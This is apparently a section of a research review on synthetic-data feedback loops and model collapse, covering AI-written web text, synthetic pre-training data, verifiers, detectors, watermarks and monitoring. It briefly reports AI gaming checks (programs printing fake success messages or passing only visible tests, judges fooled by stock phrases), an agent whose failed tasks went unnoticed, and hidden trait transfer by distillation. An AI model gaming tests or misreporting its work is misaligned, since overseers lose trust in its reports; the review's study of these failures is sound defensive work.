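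To find an unknown trait, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a change that is nearly identical in every copy. Changes in skills vary with the task, so their method divides each direction's average change by its variance. A skill with an average change of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 0.4, while a trait with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 100. The method recovered animal preferences that had not been specified in advance, and removing the direction it found suppressed them. It assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks, so it could miss a disposition that helps the model perform well on them.

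## Evidence from web text and large-scale pre-training

Most of the loops described so far were deliberate experiments on small models, with a known synthetic fraction. The largest loop is unintended and runs through the web. Whether it harms current models depends on how much model-written text reaches their training sets and how that text affects them. Researchers have measured the amount better than the effect.

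### How much web text comes from models

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, examined 490,000 English-language pages for the Pew Research Center, drawing 10,000 at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing or substantial AI editing. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that score. The Pew Research Center puts the share at 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

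The overall figure is lower because a crawl collects old pages along with new ones. If the detector flags 35% of newer pages and 1% of older ones, the overall figure is 10% when newer pages make up about a quarter of the crawl. The 35% is closer to the synthetic fraction α, which counts only newly added data. But it also includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited, so α is probably lower than 35%.

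AI text is also unevenly spread. The table gives the percentage of pages flagged, averaged over the first half of each year.

| Domain | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.7% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The .gov figure for 2026 amounts to about five pages out of 669, so the small changes in the last two rows may be noise.

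The detector flagged about 1% of pages in 2021 and 2022, when almost none can have been AI-written. Correcting for these false positives lowers the July 2026 figure to about 9%, though the correction ignores any AI pages that the detector missed. The detector is much less reliable for single pages than for totals. When the Pew team also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, the two classified 96% of them the same way. But because most pages are human-written, two unrelated detectors with the same flagging rates would have matched on about 90% by chance. If both detectors flagged equally many pages, roughly a third of the pages flagged by each were not flagged by the other. Their overall percentages were close, but this is weaker support than it seems because the team had chosen the 0.2 threshold to match the commercial detector.

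The 35% figure is also weak because it relies on pages with a publication date. Only 10% to 15% of pages have one, which leaves at most 1,500 from the July sample. The sampling error is therefore at least 2.4 percentage points, but which pages carry dates matters more. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops do, and they may use AI at a different rate.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, got the same figure with a different method. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive by the month the archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each through the commercial Pangram detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

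The match between the two figures is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both studies used detectors from the same company and could share errors. The figures also cover different sets of pages. The archive figure describes new sites in mid-2025, while Pew's covers every dated page since late 2022, including many from months when AI text was still rare. If both studies were accurate and AI use kept rising, the share among the newest pages in 2026 should be higher than Pew's average, which would put it well above 35%. Both studies indicate that the share is large and has grown quickly, but neither establishes its current level.

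### From a crawl to a training set

Many developers pool several years of crawls, which dilutes recent text. Averaging Pew's eleven half-yearly figures for .com pages gives 3.5%, of which about one percentage point is probably false positives. Removing duplicates raises the share again, because an old page that appears in every crawl then counts only once, the same as a new page.

Filtering can raise or lower the synthetic share of a training set. A filter that favours university and government sites would remove much of the AI text. One that favours a polished, encyclopaedic style might increase its share, as the experiment with pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia suggested. Developers also add books, code and licensed material, and Common Crawl leaves out pages behind paywalls and logins. The synthetic share of a real training set could therefore be far from both 10% and 35%, and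 an outsider cannot work it out from the crawl.

Even a 35% share of synthetic data would be below the 50% at which such data begin to slow learning in Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian model. But the model assumes that synthetic data are unbiased, whereas AI text on the web differs from human text in consistent ways.

### Whether the web is becoming more alike

Dolezal and colleagues compared web pages flagged as AI-generated with other pages. They represented each page's meaning as a vector and measured the similarity between pairs of pages, on a scale where 1 means identical. Flagged pages had an average similarity of 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Average similarity was also higher in months with more AI text. The average positive-sentiment score of flagged pages was about twice that of other pages.

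The effect on the web as a whole is smaller than 33%. If 35% of pages are AI-written, only about 12% of random pairs consist of two AI-written pages. If mixed pairs are no more alike than human-written pairs, average similarity rises by about 4%.

The researchers found no significant correlation between AI text and either factual errors or similarity of style. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation had to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The correlation for style was 0.24. The style measure compared which three-character sequences two pages contained, so it may also be too crude to detect a shared tone.

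Pew found that among web pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent, rising from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. A group of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", also doubled in frequency, but nearly all of that rise had happened by the first half of 2024. AI text kept spreading afterwards, so newer models may use those words less. If so, each generation of models adds a different bias to the web, which would do less lasting damage than if every generation added the same one.

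These studies don't establish that AI made the web's content narrower. People may use AI mostly for marketing pages, which were already cheerful and similar to one another before chatbots existed. Comparing AI and human pages of the same type and subject would separate the two explanations. The studies also measure only web pages, and a model trained on those pages may not narrow to the same extent.

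### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Developers also add synthetic text to pre-training data on purpose, usually by one of two methods. In rephrasing, a model rewrites a real web page more clearly or as questions and answers. In generation from scratch, a model writes something new, such as a textbook chapter, from only a topic or an outline.

Rephrasing a web page can carry rare facts into the new text because the page supplies them. If a page explains how one small restaurant handles allergy complaints, a rewrite can keep that procedure even if the model had never encountered it. A chapter on food allergies generated from scratch contains only what the model has already learned or fabricates, so its rare facts are limited to those in the tail of the model's own distribution.

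*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, from researchers at Meta and Virginia Tech, compared synthetic and natural text in more than 1,000 training runs. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced the main synthetic datasets, and the natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. The table compares each mixture with natural text alone, mostly for 1-billion-parameter models.

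| Training data | Loss compared with natural text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No significant improvement |
| One-third rephrased | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Two-thirds rephrased | Similar to one-third, but slightly worse as models grow |
| All textbooks | Notably worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |

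In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%, an approximate figure because the search included 20% and 50% but nothing between them. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

The gain from rephrasing may also depend on the weak baseline. Rewriting raw web pages into clear English partly serves as quality filtering, so a developer who already filters well would probably gain less.

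These results seem to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, in which a fixed bias in the synthetic data puts a floor under the error. The researchers fitted their results with

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The estimated floor E was lower for mixtures with synthetic text than for natural text alone, and lowest with one-third clearly rewritten pages.

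Most of the conflict arises because the theory assumes that real training examples come from the same distribution as the test data, which was not the case here. The models were trained on raw web pages but tested on Wikipedia and 14 other collections of English text, so the natural training data were also biased, and synthetic text can offset some of that bias. However, the floors are extrapolated from small models, and the fits suggested that larger models tolerate high shares of synthetic text less well.

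A better generator did not necessarily produce better training text. Rewrites by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were more useful than those by the 3-billion-parameter version, but the 70-billion-parameter version did no better than the 8-billion one, and its clear-English rewrites were consistently worse. If each generation of models rewrites web text to train the next, the training text may therefore not improve just because the models do.

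All these runs covered a single round of rewriting. Over several rounds, the choice of which text to rewrite could matter a great deal. Suppose each rewrite keeps 95% of the rare facts on a page. After ten rounds, about 60% of those facts remain if each generation rewrites the previous one's output, compared with 95% if each generation rewrites the original pages.

Developers report similarly mixed results. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 argued that textbook-style data particularly improve reasoning when a large training budget leaves little more to gain from web text. They also acknowledged weaker factual grounding and more hallucination. Meta said it used synthetic reasoning data to train its Llama 4 models in a separate stage after initial pre-training. Neither developer describes reusing synthetic data over many rounds.

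### Progress at the frontier

Frontier models have kept improving while AI text spread across the web, which is good evidence against rapid, general collapse. The most direct data are in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, meaning models that have finished pre-training but have had no later training. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, so lower is better.

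GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of 37% for the correct next token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator, analyses published data on 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve showing that the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

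OpenAI's newer base models are therefore better at predicting this kind of code. They have not lost its common patterns, because a model that gave almost no probability to something frequent in the test would have scored badly. But the graph shows only the combined effect of everything that changed between models. If better methods and more compute lowered the loss by 0.20 a year while AI text in the training data raised it by 0.04, the curve would still fall steeply. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same plot against training compute, which would control for one of these factors.

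The timing of the curve doesn't establish whether AI text had an effect either. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. AI text spread across the web in those years and could be connected to the flat stretch, but gw (2026), in a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a simpler explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. That would account for both the flat stretch and the sudden drop without any effect from AI text.

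Some of the flat stretch may also be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the scores may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well overall would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. OpenAI also admits that the held-out sample is small.

Benchmark gains are weaker evidence about web data than pre-training loss, because developers can improve a model after pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. The reasoning models' combined benchmark scores still rose over time, about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Models could therefore keep improving at useful tasks even if their pre-training data had stopped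 improving.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data made training about 12 times more compute-efficient over the period, while better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Newer web datasets were thus much more useful than older ones, despite any AI text they contained. The gain may come entirely from larger crawls and better filters, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a dataset without harming the model. They expect data quality to matter less for large models.

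### What an average loss leaves out

Loss is an average weighted by how often each kind of text occurs in the test:

average loss = Σ (share of tokens in group i) × (loss on group i).

If one token in a thousand depends on rare knowledge and the loss on those tokens doubles from 2 to 4, the average loss rises by 0.002. At the rate of improvement since February 2026, progress on the other tokens would offset that increase in about five days.

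OpenAI's test is even further from measuring rare knowledge because it consists of one company's code, which contains little or nothing about minority languages, local history or uncommon diseases. If models wrote part of that code, the score also partly reflects how well new models predict older models' output.

In the pre-training experiments, synthetic text contained a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl, yet models trained on mixtures that included it had lower average loss. Loss was higher on words that were common in the test but rare or absent in a training set, including some Danish and Turkish words, and no training set covered all of them.

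Loss is also a poor guide to how varied a model's answers to users are. It measures the probabilities a base model assigns to text written by others. Low-temperature sampling and preference training can later narrow the answers without changing the base model's loss. A chatbot that recommends the same few restaurants to everyone might look good in each individual conversation.

### Data that would reveal slow harm

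The clearest test of whether AI text harms pre-training would train the same model twice with the same amount of computing, once on a recent crawl and once on that crawl with the pages flagged as AI replaced by human pages of similar date and subject. Comparing a new crawl with one from before ChatGPT would mix the effect of AI text with that of newer information. The detector would miss some AI pages, leaving them in the second run, and flag some human pages by mistake, so the experiment would tend to understate the harm.

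Tests for lost knowledge would need separate scores for common and rare material. The questions should come from human sources that the developer keeps private, since a model may have memorised published ones. The tests would also need many questions. If a model answers half of 1,000 rare-fact questions correctly, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and a decline of one point per release would take several releases to notice. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

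Researchers could measure narrowing by sampling thousands of completions from each release's base model, with the same prompts and a temperature of 1, and counting the distinct ideas or facts they contain. Repeating this on the finished chatbots would help to find the cause. If only the chatbots became narrower from one release to the next, the cause would probably be the training that follows pre-training. Narrowing in the base models as well would suggest a problem with the pre-training data.

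Outsiders cannot run most of these tests on closed models because they lack the base versions and the training data. Developers could help by publishing, for each release, the share of training text from each crawl year, the amount of synthetic text they added deliberately, and an estimate of how much other synthetic text was included. Without those figures, a flat or falling score could not be attributed to the feedback loop. Any effect of the loop might also take years to appear, because the web has had large amounts of chatbot text only since late 2022 and each round requires training a model, releasing it and collecting what people publish with it.

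## Verification, provenance and monitoring

Developers who deliberately run a feedback loop can check a model's outputs before the next model trains on them. This helps when the check can tell good outputs from bad ones better than the model can. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that a small network often generated correct answers but failed to rank them first. The network computed the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). When it kept 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was correct to within 1% for 60% of the problems, but the candidate it ranked as most probable was correct for only 19%. A verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model, adds outside information about which candidates to keep.

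### Two rounds of checking

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct, and a verifier passes 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it keeps 54 correct and 8 wrong, so 87% of the kept outputs are correct. If the next model reproduces this set exactly, a second round of checking raises that share to 97%. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by 90/20, or 4.5. A verifier that passed correct and wrong outputs at the same rate would leave accuracy at 60%, however strict it was.

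Now suppose that 5% of the original outputs contain an error the verifier can't detect, so it passes 90% of those outputs too. It still passes 20% of the other wrong outputs.

| Round | Correct | Errors the verifier can see | Errors it misses | Outputs it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 66% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 83% |
| 2 | 89.9% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Long run | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% | 90% |

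The missed errors make up a growing share of the outputs as the verifier filters out the visible ones, but their ratio to correct outputs stays at 5 to 60. The pass rate climbs to 90%, the same as for a model with no errors, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would see nothing wrong. If the verifier passed 95% of the missed errors and 90% of the correct outputs, the missed errors would outnumber the correct outputs after about 46 rounds.

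### How good the verifier must be

Feng and colleagues prove a condition for a single round of training with two possible labels. Let p be the share of wrong labels, φ the chance that a correct label passes the check and ψ the chance that a wrong one does. The breakdown point is

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, a simple linear classifier trained on the labels that pass the verifier reaches 100% accuracy if p is below p* and 0% if p is above it. The condition p < p* is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, meaning that more correct labels than wrong ones pass. The threshold p* is 82% for the verifier in the example and 50% with no verifier.

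This result is less reassuring for a flexible model, which can learn a separate rule for each kind of input. Suppose most labels for one rare kind of refund claim are wrong and the verifier can't detect the mistake. The model can then learn the wrong rule for those claims, even though most labels overall are correct.

In the eigenvalue test, the researchers trained new networks on up to 10 million of the first network's answers. Without a check, the new networks did worse than the first. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. Networks trained on checked answers began to outperform the first network when p* was about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues say this threshold is close to the first network's error rate, as their theory predicts, but the match is loose because that rate was about 80%.

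Feng and colleagues also found that a model that writes better summaries is not always better at selecting them. In a test on news summaries generated by Llama-2, selection by Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random selection, while Llama-2's own selection worked better. They suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn. Comparing each summary with one written by a person worked best, but this relied on the human data that a developer would hope to replace.

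### Where verified retraining ends up

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study the effect of verifying synthetic data over many rounds. In their linear-regression model, the verifier has its own estimate of the right answer, which they call its "knowledge center", and accepts only examples that are close enough to what that estimate predicts.

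Early rounds of training can improve the model even if the verifier is somewhat biased, because discarding implausible examples removes noise. But in the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges to.

Suppose deliveries take 30 minutes on average, the model's estimate is 34 and the verifier's is 29. If each round moves the model's estimate a fifth of the way to the verifier's, it reaches 30.05 after seven rounds, then passes the true average and settles at 29. The loop still reduces the error from four minutes to one, but it would make a model that started half a minute off less accurate.

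Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits that began with only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of checking, its Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier had trained on those same 60,000 images, so the loop was passing what it had learned from them to the generator. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator's performance plateaued early or declined. Yi and colleagues think the verifier rejected too many of the harder digits, which would limit variety.

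Gains from self-training shrink over successive rounds even with an exact verifier. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the second round gained about a quarter as much as the first on easier problems and about half as much on harder ones. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance rose and then fell when every round used the same amount of filtered data. Increasing the amount each round usually gave a steadier rise.

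### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, and the harm from each mistake depends on how the developer uses the verdict. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, compared the two mistakes on programming problems, using the verdict to filter a training set of fixed size. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered accuracy on new problems by 1.6 percentage points. Hiding three-quarters of the correct programs had no measurable effect, because enough others remained to fill the set.

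The gain in accuracy from training was roughly proportional to the share of correct programs in the set. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the programs were correct, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were.

In reinforcement learning, where the verifier's verdict is the reward, rejecting a correct program trains the model away from a working solution. When Zhou and colleagues had the verifier reject a quarter of correct programs, the model's attempts during training scored 0.61 on an error-free check, compared with 0.70 when the rewards had no errors. On new problems, false rejections also seemed more harmful than false acceptances, but the difference was within the margin of error.

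Random verifier mistakes do surprisingly little damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best test score during training was 0.89 when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong outputs and rejected 5% of correct ones, and 0.87 when both rates were 30%. At 50%, where the verdicts are random, the score was still 0.78, which means that much of it didn't depend on the verdicts. Each setting had essentially one run. Consistent mistakes, which have high error coherence, are more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that they can slow training, stall it or make the model collapse, and that the verifier's overall error rate does not predict which.

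### What each kind of verifier misses

**Proof checkers** check every step of a formal proof, so they very rarely accept an invalid one. They don't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A proof that a refund program never pays out more than the order was worth would pass even if the program never paid anything. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) shows the same difficulty in chip design. Of 167 formal properties that a language model wrote from the documentation, 86 were false alarms. Many of these correctly stated a documented requirement that the chip design did not implement. A formal check can reveal such a contradiction, but not whether the documentation or the design is correct.

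**Code tests** miss errors in behavior they don't check. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), faulty test programs accepted 56% of wrong programs, including code that worked only on the visible examples or printed a fake success message. Stricter versions accepted none. The wrong programs came from a search for weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

Automatic checks also reject good work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), checking programs written by GPT-5.1 accepted only 605 of 1,566 correct outputs. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a simple maths checker rejected the right formula because the model had put a box around it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its test suite, 27 of which the developers had at first blamed on the model.

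People can notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, but they miss failures they cannot see, as when customers thanked an agent for tasks it had failed to complete. A model's suggestion can also sway people's judgment.

**Model judges** can assess open-ended work, but they often accept answers that only look right. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At those rates, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.5 instead of 4.5. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase can also fool some judges. Such tricks made Llama-3-70B accept 81% of wrong answers on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

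A fixed judge also misses a larger share of errors as the model it checks improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o-mini checked grade-school maths answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter one, probably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 missed only about 5% of wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

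The same researchers ran a loop in which the judge sent rejected answers to a stronger model and the smaller model trained on the corrections. By the judge's measure, about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong in every round, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. The smaller model also got worse. This was a single training run, but the gap between the measured and true error rates is far too large to come from sampling error.

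Combining verifiers helps if they miss different errors. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, using four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered the remaining error from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of the items against the truth and training on the results lowered it only to 22%, since most of those checks fell on items the verifier already handled correctly.

### Dates, logs and watermarks

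A developer who can't check whether a text is correct may still be able to find out where it came from. The simplest evidence is a date, and the date an archive saved a page is harder to change than the date printed on it. Almost all text archived before late 2022 was written by humans. But this text can't describe later events, so it works better as a fixed reference than as the only training data.

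Developers have more precise records of data they generate themselves. Xie and Hu recommend logging the sampling settings, filters and chain of models used for every synthetic addition. If a later model loses rare cases, these logs help the developer find the step that removed them.

Watermarking adds a detectable pattern to text while a model generates it. In one common design, the model uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half before choosing each new word, then slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of unmarked text. A count of at least 130 out of 200 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. In a shorter text, a count of at least 13 out of 20, the same proportion, would occur by chance 13% of the time. Watermarks therefore work best on long passages. Rewriting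 can weaken them, and detectors can't use them to identify text from models whose developers don't add them.

### Detectors

Detectors look for statistical signs of AI writing and need no cooperation from the model's developer. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) describes a detector that correctly classified 94.8% of texts resembling its training data. Its accuracy was 86.1% on unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4, which was not in its training data.

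Suppose 35% of a web crawl is synthetic, and a detector misclassifies 14% of the human pages and 14% of the synthetic ones. Removing every flagged page would lower the synthetic share to about 8%, but would also discard 14% of the human pages. As with quality filters, the discarded human pages could come mainly from certain dialects.

Drayson and colleagues therefore changed how often each text appeared in training instead of deleting it. If q is the detector's estimate that a text is synthetic, the text's weight is proportional to

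(1 − q)ᵇ,

where b is at least 1 and a larger b favours human text more strongly. They ran the loop for nine generations on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with 117 and 360 million parameters. Compared with training on the whole mixture, reweighting lowered the final perplexity by between 1.5% and 26%, depending on the model and settings. When half of the texts were human, it even beat a perfect filter that removed all the synthetic ones. The reweighted set was also larger than the filtered one, which may explain that advantage. Both models are small and old, and text from newer models may be harder to detect.

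*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole batches of text so that mistakes about single documents can average out. The score measures how far a batch differs from text written before generative AI in its vocabulary variety, its frequency of rare phrases and how much the probabilities assigned by three small language models vary. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of human text by mistake flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopaedic samples. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of human text brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in all six subject areas. Most of these samples came from templates, so the rates for real documents may differ.

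The test of removing flagged text was inconclusive because the contaminated set had not harmed the model. Removing three-quarters of the batches, which was more than the synthetic share, made the model lose facts that only the human documents contained.

Other methods work even when a text's origin is unknown. *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores words that the model already predicts with high confidence, which let models train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse. *No Model Required* (2026) filters texts by how unpredictable their word sequences are. After six generations, models trained with the filter used a 30% larger vocabulary than those trained without it, though this doesn't mean that their texts were more accurate.

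### What to measure in every round

The most important measurement is performance on a fixed test set of real cases that the developer never uses to choose data, settings or model versions. Choosing the version that scores highest on a test inflates that version's score. If 20 versions are all 70% accurate and their scores on a 500-question test vary independently, the best will appear about 74% accurate. The developer therefore needs a separate set for early stopping. The developer should also add a recent sample each round, because the fixed set gradually goes out of date.

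Rare cases need separate scores and a larger share of the test than they have in normal use, because a random sample of 1,000 messages would include only about ten from a category that makes up 1% of messages.

In a loop with a verifier, the developer should also audit a random sample of accepted outputs using a different method. In the earlier example, an audit of 200 outputs accepted after two rounds would find about 15 with the error that the verifier misses. Auditing more heavily where verifiers disagree would find more mistakes, but the results would then need inverse-probability weights.

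A diversity score means little without the score for human text as a baseline. Human text scored 89 on Drayson and colleagues' diversity scale. Over nine generations of GPT-2, the score fell from 88 to 25 at a temperature of 0.9. With unrestricted sampling, it rose from 95 to almost 100, but the text became incoherent and its similarity to human writing fell from 90 to 7 out of 100.

Divergence from the starting model can reveal a change that no specific test covers. The developer samples outputs x from the current model and averages

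log₂ [pₜ(x) / p₀(x)],

which estimates KL(pₜ ‖ p₀). A large value isn't necessarily bad. In the first verifier example, the rise in accuracy from 60% to 87% and then 97% corresponds to a divergence of at least 0.26 and then 0.55 bits. A sudden jump, or a steady rise without better test scores, is a reason to read samples of the output.

Every round should also include behavioural safety tests, since a model can start refusing fewer harmful requests while its general ability holds steady. The tests should cover harmful requests, flattery and unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, under several system prompts. Developers should compare the results with those of the original model, because small losses can add up. If a company accepts any new version whose refusal rate is no more than two points below the previous version's, a model that loses one point per round will pass every time, but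 after 20 rounds its rate will be 20 points lower.

### When to stop or roll back

Xie and Hu recommend green, amber and red thresholds for each measure. At amber, the developer proceeds more cautiously, and at red, it lowers the share of synthetic data, samples more varied outputs, adds real data and finally returns to the last stable version. That order suits a gradual loss of variety, but if a model already in use has become unsafe, the developer should withdraw it before trying these steps.

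The thresholds have to allow for chance. With 20 independent measures that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so in 64% of rounds. Repeating a failed test on new samples removes most false alarms. For the food-delivery assistant, the company could set these rules before the first round:

- Stop if accuracy on the real test set has not improved for two rounds.
- Stop if any rare category falls clearly below the original model's score, even if average accuracy rises.
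- Roll back at once if a repeated safety test confirms a decline from the original model.
- Pause if the verifier's pass rate rises but the audit finds as many errors as before.

A company that rolls back a faulty model also has to remove from the training pool every batch that the faulty version generated, labelled or selected. It can do this only if it recorded where each batch came from.

### Signals, symptoms and tests by type of loop

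The table applies these measures to each kind of loop. The outside signal is information that the current model did not produce or influence.

| Loop | Outside signal | Earliest symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on generated text | New human text or dated archives | Rare facts and phrases disappear | Score rare facts separately and count distinct outputs |
| People or filters choose outputs | Real data that nobody selected by the same preference | One style or topic gains share | Compare the mix of unfiltered outputs with round 0 |
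| Decisions determine which cases are observed | Outcomes of randomly chosen cases | Few records from cases the model scores low | Check outcomes in a random audit set |
| Annotators see the model's labels | Labels made before seeing the model's | Annotators agree with the model more often | Have other people relabel a sample without suggestions |
| The model labels its own data | Known correct answers | Agreement rises while accuracy stalls | Test on held-out answers and look for one repeated answer |
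| Model judges or users supply ratings | Independent experts or later outcomes | Replies grow longer or more flattering as ratings rise | Compare replies blind and check what happened afterwards |
| Traits pass between generations | Safety standards and tests set outside the loop | Behaviour shifts under some prompts | Repeat safety tests under several system prompts |
| A verifier filters outputs | The verifier, plus a different check | The pass rate rises but audited errors do not fall | Audit a random sample of accepted outputs |
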